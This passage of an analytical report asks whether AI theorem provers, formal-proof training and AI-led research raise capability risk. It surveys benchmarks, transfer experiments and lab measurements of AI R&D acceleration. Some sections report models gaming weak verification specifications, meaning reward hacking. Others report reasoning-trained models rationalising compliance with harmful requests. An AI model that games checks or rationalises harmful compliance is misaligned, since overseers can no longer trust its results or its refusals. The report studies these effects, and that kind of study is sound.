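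Alexander Wei, one of the three people on the OpenAI team, told Scientific American that they wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. His colleague Sheryl Hsu added that everything they did for the project had to be useful for building AGI. An interview on the investor Sequoia Capital's site likewise credits general-purpose techniques for using more computing power when answering. If these accounts are right, the result owed little to provers, and people concerned about capability risk should worry about general research on reasoning at least as much as about Lean.

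In a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum (Asher and Jiang, 2025), Andy Jiang found it hard to believe that nobody had tuned the model for the olympiad. Jiang added that general training techniques don't guarantee a general model, since AlphaGo Zero learned by a very general method and could only play Go. So even if OpenAI used general methods, it may not have built a general reasoner. Jiang's objection doesn't suggest that OpenAI used formal proofs in training, though, and neither interview settles whether it did.

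### Coding agents overtake the provers

In the Galois post, published the same year, an experienced verification researcher reported that they had installed fine-tuned provers from a couple of recent papers and found that none of them really helped. The provers could only prove individual theorems, while formalising a theory also involves choosing concepts, expressing them in Lean, splitting up large results and working out why something failed.

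Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, could attempt all of this, although Anthropic did not design or market it for theorem proving. It formalised about half of a research paper on concurrent programs in 2,535 lines of Lean, with the author as project manager. This was probably slower than doing it by hand, because Claude sometimes misunderstood a concept and then built on the misunderstanding. The author attributes the success to general abilities such as planning, software engineering and ordinary mathematics.

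Sosso and colleagues offer something closer to a fair race. They used CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming tasks in Lean. For each task, a system reads a description in English and writes a formal specification, which it must prove equivalent to a reference specification. It then writes a program and proves it correct. The best result in the original 2025 evaluation was one task out of 161. In a preliminary experiment, Sosso and colleagues tested only the last stage, proving given programs correct, on CLEVER and a similar benchmark called VERINA. After removing tasks that contained errors, they got these results:

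| Prover | Type | CLEVER tasks proved (of 32) | VERINA tasks proved (of 183) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Code with extra search and discussion tools | 32 | 159 |
| Claude Code | General coding agent with Lean tools | 31 | 136 |
| Aristotle | Specialised search with informal reasoning | 28 | 132 |
| Kimina-Prover | Specialised model that writes whole proofs | 7 | 34 |

The gap between Claude Code and Aristotle is small, and Aristotle was slightly ahead on VERINA's harder tasks (43 to 40). Kimina-Prover's low score is hard to compare with the Claude agents' scores because it had one attempt and no error messages, while they had three attempts and could compile as they went. The table compares complete systems, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from using a general model and how much from a good repair loop.

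In the main experiment, which covered the whole sequence of stages, three general agents solved up to 59 of the 161 tasks by CLEVER's own rule. This understates their ability, because the researchers found faults in 80 of the reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. When the agents could instead prove programs correct against their own specifications, Claude succeeded on 151 of the 157 tasks that were possible. The agents judged whether those specifications were reasonable, although the researchers inspected Claude's work. The improvement since the first evaluation comes from newer models, better tools and more time (the original limit was ten minutes), but how much each contributed is unknown.

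Some evidence still favours specialised systems. Sosso and colleagues mention Goedel-Code-Prover, a specialised 2026 system that proved 54.0% of a set of CLEVER correctness theorems, while the frontier reasoning models in the same comparison proved at most 23.6%. Specialised training evidently still helps when the general model lacks the right tools. But those tools are easy to provide. Yao gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, a simple agent loop with a search tool for Mathlib and a budget of 50 model calls, and it solved 95.0% of 423 verified-programming tasks.

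Part of the agents' advantage seems to be persistence. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, compared Claude Code with a more basic agent loop. On 18 of the 20 problems that only Claude Code solved, both set-ups followed the same mathematical plan, but the basic loop stopped with one or two gaps left. In those cases, Claude Code's finished proofs added a median of 1,402 lines, while the basic loop's partial proofs added 415. Programmers routinely edit long files until they compile, so a model can learn this skill without seeing a theorem.

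### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem tested this kind of work at a much larger scale. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents worked on it in parallel and used about six billion output tokens. They ran on a general-purpose internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run to 7–17 August 2026 and counts 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. The agents used around 200,000 output tokens per theorem on average. About 2.5 million of the formalisation's 13 million lines were generated boilerplate.

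People wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally told the agents what to work on next. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before other agents tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. The agents finished a major component, Mazur's theorem, on the evening of the fifth day. That morning, the shared plan had still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of it.

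But the first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes this platform as a unified tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents could see which results were missing and what depended on them, and could search for existing theorems by their English descriptions. Prove2Me also kept statements and proofs in separate files, which made compiling faster.

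A general model led this project without using a specialised prover, but the work depended heavily on specialised software and on people's earlier work. The proof follows a published exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument, builds on Mathlib, and includes 106 files that the agents adapted from two human-led projects. Claude formalised known mathematics and did not discover any, and a model that can reliably translate a long proof may or may not be able to invent one.

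### The 722 papers

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was about invention. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI arranged the papers into 372 groups and had given its model about 4,000 problems, so there was roughly one group of results for every eleven problems. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company attributes them to an "internal frontier model" and estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the papers came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI promised to add more as it obtained them. (Whether such a certificate should satisfy a mathematician is a separate question, which Benjamin Friedman takes up in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).)

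Some results appeared before their formal versions existed, so the model can't have needed a finished Lean proof to find them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had described the order more explicitly in August. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the results, people used it to prepare manuscripts, and it then formalised each argument. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices.

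Finding a proof in ordinary language before formalising it in Lean has a practical advantage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to a famous problem about distances between points in the plane. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it needed a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. A model searching for the idea in Lean would have had to handle all that formal detail during the search.

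Lean has therefore moved from the middle of the process towards the end. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that researchers now use it as a kind of time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Anthropic's experience is a partial exception, because the formal proofs of many of its recent results were written alongside the informal ones. Claude also appears to use partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it would run a numerical simulation. Anthropic says this "seems to help", but gives no comparison with Claude working without Lean.

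### Which way the techniques moved

Most of the visible borrowing has been by prover developers from general AI. They adopted language models, then long written reasoning, then coding agents. They also took the practice of running many agents at once from general AI. General models translated AlphaProof's problems and wrote DeepSeek's examples. Noam Brown of OpenAI, interviewed in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), describes longer thinking and larger teams of agents as ways to improve on basically any test of reasoning.

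If general models borrowed anything from theorem provers, it was most likely the training loop. OpenAI had experimented with rewarding a language model for machine-checked proofs years before it released o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. People at the company may well have applied lessons from the first project to the second. But learning from automatic checks was already familiar from games, and a general model can be trained this way without a proof assistant. A program can compare the model's answer to a sum with an answer key, or run its code against tests. If nobody had built GPT-f, general reasoning models would probably still have arrived, perhaps a little later.

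Tree search has also made a modest return. Yao used it to organise general agents, with a controlling program that branched between whole lines of work instead of single tactics. This solved a wider range of medium-difficulty tasks with fewer tokens, but a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest tasks.

Ray's condition has therefore mostly come true. AlphaProof was quite close to the souped-up AlphaGo Ray had in mind, but the strongest provers since then are models trained on a large part of the mathematical literature and on most other subjects too. By Ray's rule, work on such systems deserves no more optimism than AI research in general. Nate Soares's view that good theorem proving is nearly AGI holds up less well if it means that a good prover must be nearly AGI, since AlphaProof reached its silver-medal score with a small network that could do little else.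 Soares may still be right about research mathematics, where no comparably narrow system has kept up.

Ray's rule applies better to the models than to the tools around them. Prove2Me made an existing model far more useful for formal proof without changing its parameters. Prove2Me could still contribute to capability risk if its coordination methods also work for other large projects, but this is a different and probably smaller concern than training a stronger model.

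The order of these developments doesn't show that one caused another. Provers and general models both improved as computing power grew and language models got better, and would have done so even if neither had influenced the other. General models may still have learned from formal proofs before overtaking provers, but the companies that train them disclose too little to tell. The Galois post says that Anthropic probably trains its models on Lean benchmarks, but this is a guess. In OpenAI's account of its attempt at First Proof, a set of research problems for testing AI, OpenAI researcher James Lee wrote that a primary focus in training the company's new model was the rigour of its thinking. The model solved two of the problems early in training and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training went on. It might have gained that rigour from millions of Lean proofs or without any,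 and the two possibilities have opposite implications for concerns about training spillover. Telling them apart would require training the same model with and without formal proofs and testing both versions on other tasks.

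## Training experiments: does learning to prove improve other abilities?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains copies of one model with and without formal proofs and then tests them in other subjects. Such an experiment would settle whether learning to prove improves other abilities. Researchers have run many similar experiments with ordinary mathematics, but very few with formal proofs or verified software.

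Results about informal mathematics, formal proof and program verification are easy to confuse. A model that gets better at programming after practising algebra problems shows transfer from informal mathematics, where the model writes in English and a program compares its final answer with an answer key. Training on Lean proofs might not have the same effect. A model that has learned to prove olympiad theorems in Lean may still be unable to prove a sorting program correct.

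### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Developers mostly teach a model to reason in two ways. In *imitation*, or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce solutions that people or a stronger model wrote. In reinforcement learning, it learns from automatic checks of its own attempts, as most specialised provers do.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two on the same problems. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and about 47,000 mathematics examples. One copy imitated solutions written by a larger Qwen model, after the researchers had thrown out those with wrong answers. Another copy learned by reinforcement, with only the correct answers as a guide. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

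| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

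Imitation improved the model's mathematics almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but it made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. It also changed the model's writing more. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, the imitation-trained model used 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Many of the 158 were musings such as "Hmm" and "Wait".

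The planning scores need some caution because ACPBench consists largely of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and guessing should score higher than the untrained model's 10.7%. That model was probably not answering in the required format, and both kinds of training fixed that. The resulting jump in planning scores affects the study's summary measure, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain within it. For the non-mathematical reasoning tests, reinforcement learning scores about 80% on this measure, but only about 15% without ACPBench. On the other three tests in that group, reinforcement learning still gained an average of 9.5 points, compared with 0.9 for imitation.

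Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that imitation looked bad partly because researchers stopped training too early. They trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, their results roughly matched those of Huan and colleagues. After eight passes, scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% in science, and from 64.2% to 68.9% in instruction-following. Scores outside mathematics often fell before they rose, so a short experiment could easily test the model when its scores were lowest. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) likewise found that imitation on toy planning and card puzzles carried over better to harder versions when the examples included worked reasoning.

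It isn't clear that the mathematics itself caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues also trained the model on solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. This raised its programming score to 43.8% and its science score to 53.0%, more than training on varied mathematics solutions that had been cut down to the final write-up, without the reasoning. They suggest that Countdown taught the model habits such as checking its work and backing out of dead ends. Training on Lean might teach the same habits, since repairing a failed proof requires both.

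When trained on 20,000 programming problems instead of mathematics, the model scored 66.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 55.1% after mathematics training. On AIME 2024, it scored 60.3% after programming training and 66.0% after mathematics training, up from 14.7% before either. A developer who avoided mathematical training data and used code instead would have got a model with similar general ability and better programming skills.

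The same study found that after learning to reason at length about mathematics, models complied more often with harmful requests, sometimes after rationalizing them with phrases such as "for educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when the training solutions omitted the reasoning. So safety researchers should look for changes in how models respond to harmful requests, as well as changes in capability.

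### How far the benefits of mathematics spread

The best evidence is for transfer from mathematics to programming. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) took two models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and gave them reinforcement learning on about 49,000 mathematics problems. On LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 37.6% to 44.4% and the 14-billion-parameter model from 53.1% to 58.9%. Scores improved on every programming topic, including those with little mathematics. A follow-up, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), found the same effect with a stronger starting model. But the researchers had removed all proof questions from the mathematics data because a program can't easily mark them. The models were therefore trained to find answers, and may have learned nothing about writing proofs.

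Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested subjects further from mathematics. They used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, each on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, programming, or a mixture of other subjects that depend more on knowledge. Training in mathematics improved performance in programming, and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. They reached the same conclusion with a second training algorithm, a longer run and a Llama model from Meta. They also compared 18 published models with the models they were built from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere.

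The pattern is harder to interpret when more subjects are tested. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from each of six areas. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose readily when the model trained on other areas. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved mainly when the model trained on those tasks.

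Training on mathematics did not help most with logic, although one might have expected it to. Cheng and colleagues suggest that transfer depends mainly on how much of a subject the model saw in its original training. Qwen had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and almost any reinforcement learning made it better at using that material. Their method probably overstates transfer a little, because they kept the version from each run with the best average score across all the tests, including those outside the training subject.

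They also found that training on harder mathematics can narrow the benefit. After training on difficult problems, the smaller model scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% after training on an unfiltered mixture. But it scored 73.1% instead of 82.3% on HumanEval, a set of easy programming tasks, and almost the same on harder programming tasks. Building a strong prover requires very hard theorems, so it could improve other abilities less than the average mathematics experiment suggests, at least on easy tasks.

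These experiments barely test whether training a model on mathematics makes it better at the abilities that worry people most, such as running a long project, deceiving someone or breaking into a computer. ACPBench consists of questions about plans and does not require a model to carry one out.

### Random rewards and the missing control group

In June 2025, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on much of this research. The team trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy at random, regardless of whether its answers were right, and its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points. When they rewarded only wrong answers, the score rose by 24.1 points.

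A copy that received correct rewards went from 49.4% to 78.5%, a gain of 29.1 points. The coin-toss copy was a control with the same starting model, problems and training procedure, but its rewards carried no information about correctness. It reached 70.8%. Correct rewards therefore added only 7.7 points over random ones, about a quarter of the gain. The other three quarters were a real improvement in the test score, but the model could have got them from random rewards.

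For some models, nearly all of the gain remains after comparison with a control. With OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Llama 3.1, correct rewards raised scores, while random rewards had little effect or lowered them. Even for Qwen, correct rewards had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, whose questions appeared after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed Qwen's score on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

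Noise can improve a model, perhaps partly because the training algorithm limits how much any word's probability can change in one update. Suppose the limit is 20% and a word already has a probability of 0.85. The upper bound is then 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops the word from becoming more likely. The lower bound is 0.68, so the limit can still stop the word from becoming less likely. Random pushes up and down therefore no longer cancel out, and the model drifts towards whatever it already tended to do.

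Before training, Qwen2.5-Math wrote out its reasoning as Python code, without running it, in about 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share of Python answers above 90%. At the original accuracy, even a model that always used Python would have scored only 60.9%, so the switch in style can account for at most about half of the 21.4-point gain, unless it also made the Python answers more accurate. Shao and colleagues present the use of Python as one example of a habit that training can amplify, and warn against relying on a single family of models.

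Others think the model was recalling memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, cites a test in which researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, and found that only correct rewards produced steady progress. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the meaningless rewards switched Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

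Memory may not explain everything either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly affect how varied a model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model on strings of random tokens with random rewards, and the results differed greatly depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. On that account, the training brings out an ability the model already nearly has. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

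This matters for spillover because most of the evidence comes from Qwen models. Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues used them, while *AceReason-Nemotron* and the main experiment in *Breaking Barriers* used Qwen models already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The main comparisons in these four studies have no random-reward group. If random rewards make a Qwen model write more Python, they might also raise its programming score, and researchers without that control would attribute the gain to the mathematics training. We would expect almost any training to help Qwen with mathematics, code and science, as was found, if much of the transfer came from this effect. However, Ren and colleagues saw late gains outside mathematics in several other model families, including Google's Gemma, although they trained the models by imitation.

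Another, simpler problem is that the starting scores may be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared several reported reinforcement-learning gains with standard evaluations of the same models and found that the researchers had scored the untrained models too low. In the two imitation studies, Huan and colleagues give Qwen3-14B-Base 60.4% on MATH-500, while Ren and colleagues give it 77.8%. Starting from the second figure would reduce the reinforcement-learning gain on that test from 27 points to 10. An untrained model often loses marks for rambling or putting its answer in the wrong place, and a little training of almost any kind fixes that.

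### What training on formal proofs has shown

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. They trained a *step-checker*, a model that marks each step of a given solution as correct or incorrect, rather than a prover. They trained it on 40,000 steps from formal solutions. Isabelle labelled half of the steps, which came from proofs about school-level word problems, and an automatic logic solver called Z3 labelled the rest.

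The researchers then tested the checker on reasoning in English. An ordinary model wrote seven solutions to each problem, and the checker chose the one whose weakest step it rated highest. The most relevant version of the checker, based on Llama 3.1 8B, learned only from the Isabelle steps. Its choices were right 80.4% of the time, averaged across five tests, compared with 75.3% for the same model without the training. The tests included keeping track of shuffled objects and working out when someone was free, neither of which looks much like a proof.

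So formal labels can teach a model something useful about informal reasoning. But the checker never wrote a solution, so the experiment can't show that learning to prove makes a model better at solving problems. Part of the gain may also have come from practice at marking steps, regardless of where the labels came from. Two checkers that others had trained on ordinary mathematics provide a rough comparison. On three everyday reasoning tasks, they averaged 74.0% and 77.2%, against 80.0% for the checker with the full formal training and 74.0% for untrained Llama. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the formal training added only one point on those tasks. With a newer model, Qwen3-4B, it raised the five-test average from 86.5% to 87.2%. As a small side effect, the Llama checker became pedantic and gave a low mark to a solution for rounding 5.444… to 5.44.

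Kamoi and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Morishita and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to write formal-logic solutions. Its general reasoning improved only a little until they translated the symbols into ordinary language and used a training method designed to prevent forgetting. A step-checker has an easier task because it only answers "correct" or "incorrect". A model that learns to write formal symbols may start to write differently everywhere, much as the imitation-trained Qwen did in its resignation email.

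In a related experiment, the side effects of training depended on details such as the choice of examples. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to refute false theorems by finding counterexamples. Small Python programs, not a proof assistant, checked the counterexamples. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 30% to 50%. They also tested whether each version would accept 347 true theorems as true. With the prompt used in training, the original model accepted 27%. After imitation it accepted none, because every theorem in the training examples had been false and the model had learned to "refute" anything.

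Reinforcement learning repaired this to an extent that depended on the reward. A version rewarded only for contradicting the theorem's conclusion recognised 65% of the true theorems, while one that also got partial credit for meeting the theorem's assumptions recognised 34%. The two were equally good at finding counterexamples, so testing only that skill would have missed the difference. The remaining outside tests were all in mathematics, so the study does not show what happened to the model's abilities outside mathematics.

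Direct evidence on formal proof is therefore limited to one study of step-checkers and some related work. There seems to be no published study that compares a model trained to write Lean, Isabelle or Rocq proofs with a suitable control on programming, science, planning and agentic tasks. This gap is surprising given how many provers people have built, but developers who want the highest score on a theorem benchmark have little reason to test their models on unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

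### From theorems to verified software

The hope that provers will improve security depends on a different kind of transfer, from mathematical proofs to proofs about programs. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan calls this "a non-trivial domain transfer". Models have far less verified code than formal mathematics to learn from. They may have to write the program as well as the proof, and the specification may be faulty.

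Tan used reinforcement learning to train open models in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The success rate first rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But many specifications were too weak, and the models had learned to satisfy them without solving the intended problem, much as a "sorting" function can satisfy a weak specification by returning an empty list. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the model revise its work in response to error messages, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Anyone relying only on the verifier would have mistaken most of the first gain for proving ability.

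The thesis applies methods from mathematical provers to software and finds that they work to some extent. Its headline results don't show whether skill at proving mathematical theorems carries over to software, because the models did not first learn to prove such theorems. Kimina-Prover, built for competition mathematics, did badly on software in the comparison by Sosso and colleagues. This hints that the skill doesn't carry over easily, but the evidence is weak because the other systems had more attempts.

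A clean test would be to train one of two copies of a model on mathematical theorems in Lean, then train both in software verification in the same way. If the copy trained on theorems learned software verification much faster, funding mathematical provers would be a reasonable way to get secure software. If it didn't, a funder who cares about security could mostly ignore olympiad results and should pay for verified programs and good specifications directly.

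### What small models can show, and the experiment to run next

The models in these studies had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and usually trained on a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of problems. Experiments at this scale can refute the idea that mathematical skill automatically spreads to everything, and can expose mistakes of method such as the missing random-reward group. They can't predict how large the spillover would be in a frontier model, and the available trends conflict. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the same mathematics data raised programming scores by 17.6 points in a model with 14 billion parameters but by only 1.9 in one with 8 billion. Formal training for step-checkers, by contrast, helped the stronger model less.

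A frontier laboratory would also be unlikely to train a general model on proofs alone. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture of all six subjects usually did as well in each as a model trained on that subject alone. A laboratory would add Lean problems to a mixture that already contains mathematics, code and much else, so the relevant question is what effect they have beyond that of the other data.

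Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. They test this by comparing the model before and after training, with many attempts at each problem. On AIME problems, Cheng and colleagues found that the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one after 64 attempts, which suggests that training had mainly improved reliability. On logic-grid puzzles, the trained models solved problems that the originals did not. Chen and colleagues also found that training led to new solutions, even when they allowed 1,024 attempts. This matters for capability risk because, if proof training only brings out abilities a model already has, other training would probably have brought them out soon anyway.

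The most useful experiment would start with an open model whose training data are public, so that researchers could rule out memorised tests. They would give five copies equal computing power for training:

- One learns to prove theorems in Lean, with the kernel's verdict as its reward.
- Another gets the same Lean problems with random rewards.
- A third works on the same mathematics in English.
- A fourth solves ordinary programming problems.
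- The last trains on the usual mixture of subjects, with no Lean.

The five trained models and the untrained one would then take new tests in programming, science, planning, long agent tasks and computer security. Each model would get a few examples of the required answer format, so that a trained model wouldn't score higher just because it had already learned the format.

Suppose, for illustration, that the Lean copy gains 8 points in programming. Measuring the effect of formal proof requires comparing this with the other copies' gains. If the random-reward copy gains 5, checking by the kernel accounts for only 3 of the 8 points. If the copy that did mathematics in English also gains 8, formal proof has no special effect. If the programming copy gains 12, a laboratory that chose Lean over ordinary code would end up with a model that is worse at programming. The comparisons with English mathematics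 and ordinary code matter most, because a laboratory would probably have used the computing power for one of those instead.

A small version of this experiment would be affordable. Each of Zouak and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs took about nine hours on one consumer graphics card. Runs with Lean would take longer, because Lean needs seconds for checks that their Python programs did in a fraction of a second. Repeating the experiment at three or four model sizes would cost much more, but it would show whether the gap between the Lean copy and the others grows or shrinks as models get stronger.

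## Measurements inside AI laboratories: does proving ability speed up AI research?

Even without training spillover, provers could speed up AI development by helping AI researchers. During 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. The speedup looks large, but the figures mostly cover writing code and running experiments, and there seems to be no separate figure for proofs. Working out how much proofs could be contributing takes some arithmetic.

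### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

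The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

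The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no other change in the rate of progress. That explanation is much harder to defend when recent internal models are included.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train models. But outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Progress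 has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. That speedup looks more like the effect of a new training method than of AI doing research.

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into training it and on how efficient the training methods are. AI help with research improves only the methods, so better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and experiments, and the experiments need compute too. If labour and experiments matter equally, and compute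 keeps growing at its usual rate, Cotra's reasoning amounts to this formula:

```
overall pace = s · √L + (1 − s)
```

Here L is how many times faster the researchers work, and s is the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. The formula uses the square root of L because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. If half of earlier progress came from methods, researchers must work 9 times as fast to double the overall pace, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If two-thirds came from methods, they must work about 6 times as fast. Cotra's range is 4 to 9, and nearer 10 today because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas. The earlier guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was about 5.

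Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about a factor of 12, which seems to fit. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. METR (2026) discounted an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff partly because it is hard to get calibrated answers.

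### Longer tasks and busier agents

In a different METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate what models can do without looking at how a company uses them. They measure a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. The horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months.

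These tasks have answers that can be checked, and the models do worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Theorem proving is among the easiest kinds of work to check, so rapid progress in it is unsurprising and gives little evidence about whether models can choose a good research direction.

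OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day at the company's public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. These figures measure how much researchers use agents, so a day an agent spends on a useless experiment counts as much as a day that leads to a breakthrough.

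OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. Success rates rose between January and July, but humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own by November. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of models after training.

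Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. To lead a task means to do most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Claude led or collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

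Anthropic has also published more direct measures of programming. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculates that the figure still implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Tom's Hardware reports that, on an internal test of speeding up training code, Claude sped the code up roughly threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. This test measures programming, but the skill probably overlaps with proving that two programs do the same thing.

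### What the companies' data can show

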